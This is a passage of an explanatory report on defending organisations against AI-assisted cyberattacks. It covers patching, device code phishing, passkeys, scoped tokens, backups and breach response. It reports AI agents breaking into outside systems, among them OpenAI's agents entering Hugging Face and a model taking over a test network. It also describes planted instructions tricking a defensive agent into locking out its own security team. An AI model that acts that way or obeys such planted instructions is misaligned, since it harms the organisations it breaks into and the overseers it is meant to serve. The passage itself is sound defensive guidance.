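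On the other hand, Anthropic published evidence that its product had helped criminals steal data from thousands of organisations, and victims, regulators and nervous investors can all read it. That carries a real risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of disregarding public safety and failing to be transparent. OpenAI cited its technical report in its defence, so publishing an embarrassing account may also protect a company later. A company about to sell shares has a further reason to be careful, because investors can sue over false statements.

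These interests affect some claims more than others. Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent a theft that Claude helped commit, so its descriptions of the damage deserve a fair amount of trust. Its reassuring findings need more caution, including the absence of cyber misuse on its most capable models and GTG-50020's failure to reach an unreleased one.

Anthropic's willingness to publish embarrassing claims is weakest as evidence of their accuracy when the claims are about autonomy. Admitting that "Claude broke into forty companies with little supervision" would be embarrassing, but business customers could also take it as a sign that Claude can do long, difficult work on its own. Anthropic has also released the least data for these claims.

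## What can organisations do against attacks of this kind?

The attackers in Anthropic's report mostly got in through stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. Long-established defences against all four still work when an AI agent carries out the attack. If Olena's ministry switches off device code sign-in, Microsoft refuses the attacker's request whether a human spy or an AI agent sends it. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, still calls effective security controls the best line of defence as AI models discover more flaws. But organisations now have less time to put those controls in place.

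### How the time has shrunk

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's Mandiant in 2025. Mandiant estimated that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker released a fix.

Most organisations are far slower than that. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

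AI probably explains little of this. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before attackers' use of AI to find flaws grew sharply. Verizon instead blames the growing number of flaws organisations have to deal with. Kutscher also traces most successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures. Defenders were therefore falling behind before the attacks in Anthropic's report began.

### Sign-ins and hotel Wi-Fi

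In device code phishing, the victim approves the attacker's sign-in on a genuine page, so the surest defence is to stop accepting device codes. Microsoft recommends blocking them wherever possible. If the ministry needs codes for its meeting-room screens, it can allow them for those accounts only. Then, if Olena enters a spy's code, the spy still can't sign in to her account.

The codes' 15-minute expiry offers little protection. In a separate AI-assisted campaign, Microsoft found attackers who generated the code only when the victim clicked the link, so a day-old email still worked. Some registered a new device within ten minutes of getting in.

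Passkeys protect against a different attack, the fake sign-in page. A passkey is a cryptographic key, usually stored on the user's device, that works only with the website it was made for. If Dana lands on an imitation of Microsoft's sign-in page, her passkey won't work there, and she has no password to type in by mistake. But the passkey does work on Microsoft's real page, so she could still use it to approve a spy's device code. A ministry that adopts passkeys should therefore block device codes as well.

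Passkeys also help against phishing by phone, which the extortion groups used. Kutscher found that voice phishing started 11 per cent of intrusions in 2025, compared with 6 per cent for email phishing. With a passkey, Dana has no password or code to read out to a caller. The caller might still persuade the help desk to reset her account, so help desk staff need a reliable way to check who is calling.

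Microsoft recommends that travellers use a mobile connection instead of hotel Wi-Fi. Olena's laptop then doesn't look up website addresses through the hotel's network, so the spies can't send it false ones. Another option is a travel router that sends all her traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the ministry. If she has to use the hotel's network, she should refuse any update that comes through it and check for updates in her laptop's settings instead.

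### Keys and tokens

The extortionist known as frkoo looked for keys in published apps, and companies can check their own apps first. Marlow Tiles can scan its app for keys and other secrets before each release. If the scanner finds a storage key in a version that customers already have, Marlow has to cancel the key and not just remove it from the next version, because someone may have kept the old one.

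An organisation can also make a leaked key less useful. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) recommends replacing long-lived secrets with short-lived tokens and tying access to verified hardware, according to a summary by 1Password, which sells password managers. A one-hour token in a month-old app would have expired long before frkoo unpacked the app.

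A thief who gets a token before it expires may use it to create a longer-lasting key, as some of the extortionists did. So the token's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. Marlow's app only needs to read the stock list, so its token shouldn't give access to the customer list or allow new keys to be created.

Marlow has less control over its suppliers' security than over its own. Help Net Security reports that third parties played a part in nearly half of the breaches Verizon studied, and that only 23 per cent of third-party organisations had fully fixed gaps in multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Marlow can still limit its accounting supplier's token to sending invoices, so that an intruder at the supplier can't use it to read Dana's mail.

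Anthropic advises treating AI keys as seriously as the credentials for a company's live systems. They also need a spending limit, because a thief can run up a large bill very quickly. Suppose Marlow normally spends $20 a day on AI and sets a limit of $100 a day, with an alert at $40. A thief who goes unnoticed for three weeks can then cost it at most:

21 × $100 = $2,100

The alert should reveal the theft on the first day. But once the thief reaches the limit, Marlow's own AI tools stop working until the next day. A careful thief can also stay below $40 and keep using the key to pass as Marlow.

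### Network appliances

An organisation can't patch everything at once, so it has to decide what to patch first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a rush of updates as software makers use AI to find flaws in their own products. The agency advises starting with devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls, and working inwards. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, which covers the previous year's edition of Verizon's study, reports that organisations had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in these devices.

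On 10 June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria:

- The affected system is exposed to the internet.
- Attackers can fully automate the exploit.
- The flaw lets them take control of the system.
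- There is evidence that attackers are already using it.

If a flaw meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and also check whether anyone has already broken in. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1 per cent of flaws met all four, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new time limits. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for its matching rules. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline, which he expects to apply often.

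Patching can't stop zero-days like those the Changsha group was looking for, because no fix exists yet, but an organisation can make the flaws harder to reach. A firewall has to handle internet traffic, but its management page doesn't have to be open to the internet. If only machines inside the building can open that page, an outsider needs another way in before they can exploit a flaw in it. This also protects against the use of stolen administrator passwords, which the Changsha group used on exposed consoles.

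### Backups

The hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring back the infection. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company's main account system and keeping them in storage that nobody can alter. That way, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can't change the old copies.

Unalterable storage will also preserve an infected backup if the company made it after the break-in. The company therefore has to restore from a backup made before the intruder arrived, or test the backup on an isolated machine first. Dating the break-in can be difficult, because many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, and Mandiant has found intruders using one kind of backdoor who stayed for nearly 400 days. Without older logs, a company may have a clean backup but be unable to tell which one it is.

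### A three-hour breach at night

In one of the extortion cases, the attackers used a stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. Suppose this happens to Marlow's accounting supplier, whose security team reads the overnight alerts at nine each morning. The example's intermediate steps and their times are invented.

| Time | What the intruder does | What could stop it without a person |
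| :- | :- | :- |
| 01:00 | Uses a developer's stolen token | The token has expired, or works only on the developer's laptop |
| 01:20 | Searches for more credentials | The token opens a single project with no other keys in it |
| 02:15 | Creates an administrator account | The system requires a second person's approval |
| 04:00 | Controls the whole cloud | Very little, because an administrator can switch off most controls |
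| 04:00 to 09:00 | Copies customers' data | A limit on bulk exports that this administrator can't change |

By the time the team reads the first alert, the intruder has been inside for eight hours and in full control for five. At 100 gigabytes an hour, the intruder has taken 500 gigabytes in those five hours. An export limit of 5 gigabytes an hour would reduce that to 25 gigabytes.

Detecting the intruder at nine o'clock would still be quick by ordinary standards. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders were inside for a median of 14 days before anyone found them, whereas this attacker needed three hours to take over the cloud.

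The supplier could also set up an alert that wakes an engineer. If the search at 01:20 triggers a call and the engineer is at a computer 40 minutes later, the engineer has 15 minutes before the intruder creates the administrator account. That is enough only if the engineer knows what to do and has permission to do it.

Microsoft recommends temporarily disabling the whole account, even though this may briefly disrupt the business, because it found that ending a user's sessions can leave existing access tokens working for up to an hour. If an automatic rule ended the developer's sessions at 01:20, the intruder might be able to continue until 02:20, five minutes after creating the new account.

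An organisation can automate some of this with a sign-in risk policy, which blocks a sign-in or asks for another check when it doesn't seem to come from the account's owner. Such a policy will sometimes lock out a developer who is working late from a hotel. For most companies, stopping an intruder at one in the morning is worth that inconvenience, but a hospital might decide differently about a doctor's account.

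Teams also have less time to act on minor alerts. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A routine malware alert may therefore be the only warning before a much more serious attack.

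### Defenders' own use of AI

On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). Their statement gives no figures for how much this helps.

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, AI found serious flaws much faster than developers could repair them. By late May, developers had patched only 14 per cent of those reported.

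Each repair also creates an update that customers have to install. Suppose Marlow's technician can install 20 updates a month, which used to be enough. If software makers start releasing 40 a month, Marlow will be 120 updates behind after six months. Defenders' use of AI could therefore leave some organisations more exposed for a while, particularly if attackers study the fixes to work out the flaws.

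Software makers can avoid part of this by finding flaws before they release a product. Anthropic, as quoted by Salt Data, tells developers to assume that someone will eventually find any bug that reaches a live product. If developers fix a flaw before release, they don't have to issue an update for it, which could give attackers a clue.

There is much less evidence on whether AI helps catch intruders. In principle, an agent could read the supplier's alert at 01:20 and disable the account within seconds. But it would need permission to disable accounts, and an attacker who tricked it with planted instructions could then use it to lock out the security team. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* warns that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. A safer design would let the agent suspend an ordinary account for an hour but require a person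 to approve anything more drastic.

### Are established controls enough?

In the CyberScoop article *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed security specialists who think established controls can largely manage the risks from AI. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent incidents seriously, but thinks predictions of doom distract people from making their systems more secure. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, wants companies to monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for abnormal behaviour. He accepts that this will mean losing some speed and capability.

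These specialists were mainly discussing AI companies' own agents that had broken into outside systems, so their confidence only partly applies to attacks by criminals. Marlow can't restrict a criminal's agent the way OpenAI can restrict its own, so it has to rely on its own defences.

The Five Eyes agencies were more alarmed and wrote that the timeline for the coming change "is not years, it is months". CyberScoop took this to mean that models with advanced hacking abilities would be widely available to the public within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them.

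But the agencies recommend much the same measures as the less alarmed specialists: exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach. The agencies acknowledge that these actions "are not new". The two groups disagree mostly about how much time organisations have.

Established controls would have blocked or limited most of the break-ins whose methods Anthropic describes. The exceptions are attacks through unknown flaws, such as the hacktivist's WordPress exploit. However, organisations can be slow to act. According to Help Net Security, third-party organisations took close to eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions that Verizon found in its study. An attacker who needs three hours can easily find a company that hasn't fixed them yet.

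Established controls may also protect less well against newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's hardened test network in every run, although nobody was defending it. This result is a good reason to have staff or automated systems ready to respond at night, but not to give up on passkeys and patches.

A firm of forty people like Marlow probably can't pay for a night shift, and its technician may never have heard of device codes, so it depends on its software's default settings. The Five Eyes agencies want secure-by-default products to become standard. If Microsoft blocked device codes for every customer that had never used them, Marlow would get that protection without doing anything.
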